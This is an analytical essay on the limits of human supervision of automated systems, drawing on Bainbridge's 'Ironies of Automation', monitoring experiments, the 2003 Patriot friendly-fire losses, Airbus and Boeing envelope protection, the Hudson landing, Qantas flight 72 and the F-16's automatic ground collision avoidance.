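Early warning helps only if the supervisor can still do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation tends to destroy that ability. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people would expect.

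Bainbridge's argument begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to remove them. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. They also automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks. One of these is to take over when the automation fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the process like a beginner. This operator has to wait for the effect of each action before trying the next, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The process is also likely to be abnormal when the operator takes over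 and need better control than usual.

Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades. People recall it easily only if they use it often, and they learn it by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching doesn't replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

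Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A supervisor summoned by an alarm has no such preparation. Anyone who must act within seconds acts on very little information, and a well-founded decision requires time to check and think. Automation can increase the time needed to understand the process from almost nothing to many minutes, while the time available stays the same.

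People can't sustain the constant monitoring that would solve this. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm must therefore detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because they can copy out the readings without taking them in.

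Supervision is harder when a computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account. A supervisor cannot check such decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. That judgement is a poor check if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, and Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

That conclusion is a little too strong. A pilot doesn't need to reproduce an autopilot's calculations to see that the aircraft is sinking too fast. People can often judge a result they could not have produced themselves, provided they see it in time to reverse it. Her conclusion is most convincing where the result appears only when it is irreversible, as when a missile hits its target.

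Bainbridge also thought the job was among the worst kinds because it is boring but carries responsibility. At one automated plant, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training, because they rarely need a human and so give operators little practice.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title, Barry Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by late 2016 and judged that the problems it raised were still unresolved. Strauch had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, and he wrote as companies were developing self-driving cars for large-scale use. The citation count shows that the paper was influential but doesn't establish that its arguments are correct, and Bainbridge mostly reasoned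 from other people's studies.

### Experiments on monitoring and recovery

Strauch describes an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel that supports the central claim. People who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored automation doing the same work.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied how automation's reliability over time affects the person monitoring it. In their first experiment, 24 people used a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they also had to catch any fault the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about 33 percent of the missed faults when reliability was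 constant and about 82 percent when it varied.

In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the faults whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. The poor results in the first experiment therefore came from dividing attention between tasks when the automation seemed steady. Few pilots or plant operators have only one thing to watch, so the better result rarely applies to them. Real autopilots also fail far less often than the laboratory automation did, which should make their failures harder to catch.

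A supervisor who detects a failure still has to recover from it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that advises on decisions or makes them, and then let the program fail. People who had lost awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions afterwards. They lost less awareness when the design left them more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working through problems. Researchers call supervisors "out of the loop" when they have lost track of the process, or the skill to run it, because the machine has been running it.

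In the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, more automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. This decline was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. Given Jamieson and Skraaning's objections, the safest conclusion is that handing over the choice of action can slow a person's recovery from a failure. How much it slows a trained crew in a real cockpit remains uncertain.

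### Three flights

Accidents can show what happened to experts, although each is a single case that investigators studied because it went wrong. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco when its rightmost engine failed. The uneven thrust began to turn the aircraft. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it compensated by lowering the left wing while the pilots concentrated on the falling airspeed.

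After failing to restore the speed, the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand. This removed the correction that had kept the aircraft straight, and the aircraft rolled to the right, dropped its nose and dived. The captain regained control at 9,500 feet, more than 31,000 feet lower. The captain had final authority, but using it set off the dive because the autopilot's corrections had masked how much correction the aircraft needed. Two years earlier, Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that people don't notice the trend until it is beyond control. She wanted automation to fail obviously and to alert people to unusual changes in the quantities it was holding steady.

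The Strasbourg crew in 1992 had their autopilot in the wrong descent mode, but no component had failed. They believed their entry was correct, so they had little reason to look for a mistake. A crew in this position may in principle have minutes to intervene but not use them.

In 1994, the pilots of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse were testing how the autopilot handled a climb with one engine out. They engaged it six seconds after takeoff, with a target altitude of 2,000 feet. The aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute on both engines, and the autopilot used that rate to calculate how to level off smoothly. Eight seconds after takeoff, the crew reduced the left engine to idle. At the same moment, the autopilot entered its altitude-acquisition mode without the pilots realizing it.

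With one engine idling, the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet per minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to reach the higher rate it had calculated, and that mode had no limit on the nose's angle. The pilots saw that something was wrong but could not work out what the autopilot was doing or why. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, the nose was 31.6 degrees above the horizon and it was too late to recover.

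Disconnecting the autopilot earlier might have saved the Toulouse aircraft, even if the crew had not yet understood the problem. Near San Francisco, disconnecting it without understanding the problem caused the dive. A rule such as "if in doubt, switch it off" would therefore have been right at Toulouse but dangerous near San Francisco. A supervisor often has to understand at least part of the problem before intervening, and the Toulouse crew ran out of time to do that.

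### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, shows how the time condition can fail even when a crew has more time than a terrain warning gives a pilot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, later investigated why.

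*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of the Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale, except that the operator can also abort a missile in flight. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower, more crowded airspace, where it was much easier to confuse one object with another. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army directed units not to use the automatic mode. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 changed attitudes to the mode.

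The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The aircraft's descent matched the computer's criteria, which covered many such missiles worldwide rather than just those Iraq was known to have. The battery queried the aircraft's identification system but got no answer, probably because of a power fault that the Tornado's crew could not see. The Patriot crew launched a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado.

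The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, at least as long as an airline pilot has after a terrain caution. That was plenty of time to refuse, but they lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by a radio relay through another battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. A working data link would have helped them more than a longer deadline alone. They also had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, which all coalition aircraft used, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

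Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But if the threat had been real, waiting might have killed the Patriot crew. The crew followed their rules of engagement, and by the ministry's account they launched the missile themselves. Hawley attributes both losses to the way the Army had adopted automatic operation, but a human approved this shot. Level-5 approval did not protect the Tornado because the person approving relied on the same classification as the machine.

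After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any firing. They kept the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, making the launchers ready was enough to start an engagement, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

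As in the Strasbourg error, a person gave a clear order and the machine's mode gave it a different effect, but this machine controlled a weapon. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who in its view had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. He doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, and without knowing they had made a mistake, they would have had no reason to abort the missile.

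Trust was a poor guide because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compares the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights. Two shoot-downs in 41,000 flights is an error rate of only about one in 20,000, but with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even that rate makes a substantial share of the targets friendly. The crews needed to know this to judge an alert, but their training had taught them to trust the system.

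The same board assessed Patriot's missile defence as a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas. Eight of those engagements certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Automation contributed to that result, and the board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require it. But the board criticised the Army for using a system designed for heavy attacks in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

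Bainbridge's ironies appear throughout the explanation. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing's conclusion that some of the skills for tracking other air traffic had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Hawley found that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but warnings about it never reached operator training. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

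Much of this was foreseeable. Hawley had written a paper on the risks of automated air defence in 1992, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him he had predicted everything that happened in it. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, but *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a revised version of the paper, rests on research that was available well before the war.

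### What the remedies achieve

After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace but added a step before firing. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that step, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No further ballistic missiles came, so the rule was not tested in combat.

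The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army changed its procedures and began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But according to Hawley in 2017, it had not substantially lengthened training, and operators still moved on before becoming proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script. These tests are evidence that the partial changes were not enough, but they don't show that longer and better training would have failed, since the Army had not tried it.

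Hawley became more pessimistic. In 2007 he recommended redesigning the system around effective human supervision and training crews to a higher standard. Ten years later, he wrote that he was no longer sure what adequate training for such a job would be, and that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

Bainbridge had already explained that operators can keep their manual skill by controlling the process for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator, which must be very realistic if they need fast and accurate reactions. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for those faults has to teach general strategies. She noted that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

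A display that shows the target value beside the actual one helps an operator check the automation only if the operator looks at it, and people stop looking at a display that almost never shows a fault. Bainbridge speculated that a display that is very easy to read may also leave the operator knowing less about the process, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it.

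Tests of computer assistance gave mixed results. In one study that Bainbridge cites, computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. A third found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Help from a machine seems most useful when the person is busy with something more important.

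That suggests varying the supervisor's involvement instead of fixing it. In the 1993 experiment, people monitored better when the automation's reliability varied, but nobody would make an autopilot less reliable to keep a pilot alert, and Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would destroy the operator's trust. A safer approach is to pass the task back and forth between the person and the machine. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which performance was better when the allocation changed during operation than when it stayed fixed. But each handover can cause confusion about who is doing what, and people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

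Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's idea to the field's usual solutions (training, procedures, design and automation) and argue that these can also increase the problems they are meant to reduce. The F/A-18 loss is a good example, since commanders added the extra launcher step as a safeguard and it triggered the loss. But the step was also a hurried change to a system whose modes the director either did not know or forgot, and a better-designed safeguard might have worked.

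Bainbridge advised fitting the remedy to the time available. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown will do. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. When a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will work. She concluded that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

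## Machines that limit what the human may command

An aircraft can stall within seconds of a pilot pulling the nose up too far. Bainbridge advised that only a reliable automatic response can handle failures that develop this quickly. Airbus built such a response into the flight controls of the A320 and its successors. The pilot still flies the aircraft, but the computers carry out the pilot's commands only up to a fixed limit, so the aircraft may not do everything the pilot commands even with the autopilot off.

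### From the stick to the control surfaces

On older airliners, cables or hydraulic lines connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces, so a bigger pull moves the surfaces further. Fly-by-wire removes that connection. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a study of the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, an A320 pilot uses a sidestick to request an outcome. A computer calculates how far the surfaces must move to produce it and sends electrical signals to the actuators that move them. Only the rudder keeps its mechanical link.

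In normal flight, the pilot pulls or pushes the stick to request a load factor, which is the lift from the wings divided by the aircraft's weight and equals 1 g in steady level flight. A computer closes the loop between the stick and the control surfaces, so even flying by hand is a mild form of supervisory control.

A computer in that position can also block a command. The A320's computers limit the load factor, bank angle, speed and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Too large an angle of attack makes the wing stall and lose much of its lift, and too high a load factor can damage the airframe. Engineers call the safe range of these quantities the flight envelope, and they call the programming that keeps an aircraft inside it envelope protection.

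### Approaching a limit

As an aircraft slows, it needs a larger angle of attack to stay up, so the airspeed display can warn the pilot before it reaches the angle-of-attack limit. The display marks the lowest speed the pilot should select, about 1.23 times the stalling speed. Further down the scale, a black and amber strip begins at the speed where angle-of-attack protection takes effect, and a red strip begins at the speed corresponding to the maximum angle.

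The angles depend on the flap setting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) gives the values below for the aircraft that landed on the Hudson, with its flaps at their second setting.

| Angle of attack | What the sidestick does |
|---|---|
| Below 14.5° | Requests a load factor, as in ordinary flight |
| 14.5° to 17.5° | Sets the angle of attack directly; if the pilot lets go, the angle returns to 14.5° |
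| 17.5° | Full back stick can request this angle but no more |

The two figures were 8 and 11 degrees before the crew selected that flap setting. Other software features can also weaken a nose-up command before the aircraft reaches the maximum.

All this applies only in "normal law", the control rules the computers use while the equipment they depend on is working. If enough computers, sensors or hydraulic supplies fail, the system changes to "alternate law", which has fewer protections, or to "direct law", which has none. Without reliable measurements, a computer has no basis for overruling a pilot, but the crew then loses protections just when they are dealing with other failures. Young, Stanton and Harris, in *Driving automation*, cite a 1997 study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods in which many pilots described being surprised when a protection they had counted on did not intervene.

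### Hard and soft limits

A hard protection is a limit that the pilot can't override in normal operation. For its 777, Boeing chose soft protection, which resists the pilot but can be overridden with extra effort.

Young and colleagues take the two makers' reasons from a 1995 article. Airbus held that existing technology could stop pilots from accidentally exceeding safety limits, and that using it would protect the airframe. Boeing saw automation as a tool to help pilots and wanted them to be able to override it. On Boeing's 777, the control yoke becomes harder to move if the pilot banks past a set angle or keeps pulling back as the aircraft slows below its minimum manoeuvring speed. A pilot who persists can still use the aircraft's full capability.

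The two designs differ most plainly in load factor. Airworthiness rules require airliners to withstand at least 2.5 g without lasting damage, and 1.5 times that load without breaking. An Airbus pilot can't pull more than 2.5 g, even in an emergency, while a 777 pilot can risk bending the aircraft to pull out of a dive more sharply.

The 777 begins to resist banking much earlier. Young and colleagues give the angle as 3.5 degrees, presumably a misprint for 35, since airliners routinely bank more steeply than 3.5 degrees. In a level turn, the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so 35 degrees produces only about 1.2 g, and it takes about 66 degrees to reach 2.5 g. A soft limit can start that early because a pilot with a good reason to exceed it can do so with extra effort. A hard limit has to be close to the real danger, or it would block manoeuvres that pilots need.

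On the 777, the pilot has final authority over how the aircraft manoeuvres. On an Airbus in normal law, the pilot has that authority only within limits that the machine enforces, even when the autopilot is off and the pilot is flying by hand.

Pilots of both aircraft can still disable the system. The 777 has a switch that disconnects its primary flight computers. On an Airbus, the pilot has to switch off equipment that the protection depends on. In November 2014, blocked angle-of-attack sensors caused a Lufthansa A321 to push its nose down while climbing away from Bilbao. European regulators then instructed crews in that situation to switch off two of the three air-data units, which forces the computers out of normal law. An Airbus pilot therefore has final authority over whether the machine may impose limits, but can use it only if there is enough time to work out what is wrong and reach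 the right switches.

The contrast is between two designs more than two companies, because Boeing later departed from its own philosophy with the 737 MAX. That plane's software could push the nose down against the pilots' efforts.

### The Hudson landing

On 15 January 2009, a flock of geese disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549, an A320, about two minutes after it left LaGuardia airport in New York. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that drives a spare generator. The crew's checklist included this step, but Airbus had designed the checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, and the crew never got that far through it. The NTSB found that if the unit had not been started, the aircraft would not have stayed in normal law, its standard flight-control mode, and would have lost its protection against stalling.

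The aircraft needed its angle-of-attack protection. Sullenberger believed he was holding a safe speed, but over the last 200 feet the A320 was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed he should have selected. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but its terrain warnings take priority and probably silenced it. The angle-of-attack protection became active at about 150 feet and stayed active until touchdown. In the last 50 feet, Sullenberger pulled the stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the impact.

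The NTSB concluded that the protection allowed him to do this without any risk of stalling. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

The investigators also had reservations. An Airbus simulation showed that the computers had weakened the captain's nose-up commands during the final seconds. The FAA says the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose just before touchdown. The stick was fully back at touchdown, but the angle of attack was between 13 and 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5. The aircraft hit the water at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the 3.5 that Airbus had assumed when it certified the A320 for landing on water, and the impact broke open the rear fuselage.

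How much this mattered is uncertain. The NTSB attributed the hard touchdown to low speed and also judged that the aircraft had delivered the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that time. The second judgment is hard to reconcile with at least 3.5 degrees of unused margin, unless the aircraft's state was changing too fast for the computers to use the margin safely, which the NTSB did not claim. Investigators also had pilots attempt the landing in a simulator, and only one of 12 usable attempts, by an Airbus test pilot, avoided too steep a touchdown. All the attempts used a simulated A320, so they don't show what a pilot could have done without the limit.

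The case for the protection is partly an inference. An unprotected aircraft might have stalled under the same pull, but a pilot who knew the aircraft could stall would probably have pulled less.

The training was more clearly at fault. Airbus had not taught pilots that the protection could weaken their commands, and nobody had told Sullenberger. This did not meet Billings's condition that pilots know a machine's rules beforehand. The NTSB recommended that airlines start teaching pilots about this effect.

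### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it abruptly pitched down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) identifies the cause.

The aircraft had three air-data units so that no single fault would make its flight computers act on false data. Normally the computers compared all three values for angle of attack and used the average of the first two. If either of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for an isolated false reading, or "spike". But that day one unit began sending repeated spikes marked as valid data, probably because it was labeling the value of one measurement as another. The software could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

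The computers accepted a false value and responded as if the nose were dangerously high. They pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft dropped 650 feet. Almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown to the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

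The first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. No crew could have diagnosed the fault and disabled the system in that time, so the pilots' remaining authority was useless. They had more time before the second pitch-down, but by then they were dealing with a stream of warnings, most of them false.

The flaw was in how the software filtered its data. Soft protection that only made the controls heavier might have done less harm with the same readings, but any computer that moves control surfaces needs reliable data, whether or not the pilot can overpower it.

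The ATSB knew of no other case in which this flaw had changed an aircraft's path in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Airbus has since redesigned the software. Considering only the harm from this flaw, the protection would have been justified if it had prevented one accident of similar severity over the same hours. The total risk from false interventions is greater, because other faults can also cause them, as the Lufthansa incident showed.

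### The A320 recall of 2025

A more recent incident looks similar but is harder to interpret. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude. RNZ (2025) reported that several passengers were hurt and the aircraft made an emergency landing at Tampa. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. European regulators then barred the affected aircraft from carrying passengers until operators had replaced or modified the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. The restriction affected some 6,000 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025).

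In January, the US regulator published a matching order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The current European order, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), took effect on 22 July 2026. It still bans the suspect version of the computer but allows more alternatives. EASA warns that in the worst case the elevator could move without any command and overload the aircraft's structure.

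FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that the suspect software version came with an update intended to protect against loss of control. Nobody has shown that an envelope protection acted on false data in this incident, as one did on Qantas 72. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, and EASA describes a computer malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

At the time of the recall, it was not even clear why the remedy should work. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin (2025) pointed out that the European order referred to replacing or modifying a computer, while press reports described a return to older software. He thought the newer hardware might be more vulnerable to radiation, or the newer software might respond to conditions that corrupted data could falsely indicate. Only the second explanation would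 be an argument against adding protections, because each new rule for intervening would give the computer another way to intervene by mistake.

### What could settle the dispute

The best argument for a hard limit is that it lets the pilot react faster. A pilot who receives a collision warning can pull the stick fully back at once, and an Airbus will apply full thrust and climb without stalling. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull, because pulling too gently gives up height and pulling too hard risks a stall.

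Defenders of soft limits reply that designers can't foresee every situation in which a pilot may need to exceed them. Young and colleagues cite the China Airlines 747 that dived near San Francisco. Its captain recovered by exceeding the aircraft's normal limits, which substantially damaged it. They argue that a hard limit would have made the recovery impossible, though they concede it might also have prevented the dive. "Impossible" seems too strong, because the aircraft levelled out with 9,500 feet to spare. A gentler recovery might have worked, though nobody appears to have established whether it would.

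The same researchers counted the major accidents of modern Airbus and Boeing airliners over about 20 years. They classed six of the 12 Airbus accidents and three of the 13 Boeing accidents as related to automation. They concluded, with reservations, that hard automation seemed to cause more problems. They acknowledged that they had not adjusted for the number of aircraft, or for the more frequent takeoffs and landings of short-range types.

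More importantly, the count hardly tests envelope protection. None of the Boeing accidents involved a 777, the aircraft with the soft protection in question. The Airbus accidents include Strasbourg and Toulouse, where the crews misunderstood an autopilot mode and no limit blocked their commands. Young and colleagues attribute the outcome of only one of the six to a protection overriding the crew. In that accident, at Bilbao in 2001, an A320 met turbulence on its approach, the protection prevented the crew from breaking off the landing, and the aircraft landed heavily, but nobody died.

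Better evidence would come from flights in which a pilot reached a limit. Flight recorders on the 777 could show how often pilots push through the resistance, and whether doing so saved or endangered the aircraft. Airbus recordings could show how often the protections activate and how often they are wrong. Accident reports can't supply these figures because they don't cover flights in which a stall was prevented.

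A simulator trial could compare hard and soft limits by having the same crews fly terrain escapes, dive recoveries and sensor failures under each. Researchers have compared the two in experiments with car drivers, but avoiding another car is a different task. For airliners, the public arguments for each design still rest largely on single accidents and on claims about what would have happened under the other design.

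A trial should also include designs between the two. *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, describes a NASA concept in which the stick pushes back as the aircraft nears a stall. If the pilot does nothing, that force returns the aircraft to safety, but the pilot can overpower it. The stick's position always matches what the computers are telling the control surfaces to do, so a pilot in Sullenberger's position would feel the computers weakening his command as it happened. If a false reading like the one on Qantas 72 triggered the force, the pilot could overpower it at once instead of looking for a switch, although passengers might still hit the ceiling before the pilot took hold of the stick.

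## Machines that act when the human does not

In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a terrain warning but still flew into a mountain. According to Inagaki, they had planned to fly past Cali, turn round eight nautical miles south of the airport and land towards the north. Because they were far behind schedule, they accepted the controller's offer of a straight-in landing from the north. This left the aircraft too high, so the pilots extended the speed brakes, panels that add drag, to descend faster.

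The pilots then misunderstood a clearance and gave the flight management computer the wrong command. After a couple of unnecessary turns they no longer knew where they were, and the aircraft was descending among mountains. When the "Pull Up" warning sounded, the pilot pulled back hard and applied maximum thrust. But the speed brakes were still extended, and the aircraft could not retract them automatically.

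Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have had a mechanism to retract the speed brakes automatically. He can hardly imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes at the same time, so a machine that detected both could have retracted the brakes to match the pilot's latest intention, which was plainly to climb. The pilot had no time to look for mistakes made minutes earlier. Inagaki says such a mechanism could have prevented the accident, but he doesn't calculate how much height the aircraft would have gained, so his general argument is stronger than his claim about this flight.

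The proposal is modest, because the pilot has already chosen the goal and the machine only removes an obstacle to it. A pilot who did want the brakes could extend them again. But the proposal works only for contradictions that designers have listed in advance, and Inagaki himself holds that designers can't foresee everything. It also doesn't help when the latest instruction is the mistake, as at Strasbourg. And if the pilot has done nothing, the machine has no recent action from which to infer an intention.

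### Recovering a fighter at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fail to act because they are unconscious. Hard turns drain blood from the brain, and a pilot can black out while the aircraft is pointing at the ground. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a fatal F-16 crash during display practice in Nevada in April 2018. The pilot reached 8.56 g in a descending half-loop, lost consciousness for about five seconds, and began moving the controls again about one second before impact. The report's summary doesn't mention any automatic recovery system, so the crash is not evidence for or against one. It does show that even an early warning may be useless on its own.

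The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed for cases in which the pilot does not act. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it, and it entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It locates the aircraft by GPS and stores a digital map of the terrain, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The computer uses the aircraft's position, motion and known performance to predict repeatedly whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

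If a collision is imminent, Auto GCAS prompts the pilot to act. A pilot who pulls up hard keeps control. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Host explains in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is out of danger.

The hard pull allows the computer to wait. If an aircraft holds a constant speed and its wings are already level, the height it loses while pulling out of a dive is

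*height lost = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]*

where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, γ the dive angle and n the load factor. At 400 knots in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull loses about 470 feet and a 2 g pull about 1,780 feet. At that rate of descent, the difference gives the pilot almost four more seconds before the computer has to act. A real system also has to allow for the time needed to roll level and for errors in the map and the measured position.

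Those seconds matter because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. A system that intervened as early as an airliner's terrain warning sounds would keep interrupting manoeuvres that the pilot had under control. A pilot who still hasn't acted shortly before impact is much more likely to be unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Waiting rules out most of the harmless reasons for not acting, although the computer still can't detect the pilot's intent, which was Billings's worry.

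LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, turned this reasoning into requirements for light civil aircraft. Their team included people who had tested Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35. The system must do no harm, must not interfere, and must prevent collisions. The last two requirements conflict because the longer the computer waits, the less it interferes but the smaller its margin for clearing the terrain.

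They consider interference a safety problem because pilots of light aircraft often ignore or switch off warning systems that activate needlessly. They therefore want a civil Auto GCAS to have a lower rate of needless activations than existing terrain avoidance systems.

Light aircraft also have gentler autopilots, which generally command less than 2 g, so by the formula above they would have to intervene much earlier than an F-16's does. LeClair and colleagues report that early flight tests were more encouraging, because the computer could choose among several escape paths and didn't always need a hard pull. The tests covered only 61.3 flight hours. The experimental system avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely activated without need, but its software had critical deficiencies.

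A gentle autopilot also has a safety advantage. If the collision-avoidance computer is separate from the autopilot and sends it a false command, the autopilot still moves the controls only at its normal rates. The aircraft may start an unwanted climb, but the fault should not push the controls to their limits. LeClair and colleagues still warn that a single failure could cause a catastrophe if the pilot doesn't step in quickly, and they require a disconnect that immediately returns manual control. The F-16's system also has an override.

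Inagaki describes this as authority that changes with the situation. The system stays at level 4 while the pilot is responding and rises to level 6 if the pilot isn't. Level 6 somewhat overstates the pilot's control, since an unconscious pilot can't veto anything and an alert one has very little time to do so. An alert pilot's control depends largely on whether the override still works once the pull-up has begun.

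### Counting the saves

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country blacked out in an F-16 while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that Auto GCAS took over and rolled the aircraft upright. Lockheed Martin adds that the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. The pilot later met members of the squadron that had tested the system. In 2001, that squadron had lost a pilot, Major Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, in a similar crash. Their jet didn't have Auto GCAS, and the squadron's commander said the system could have saved them, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

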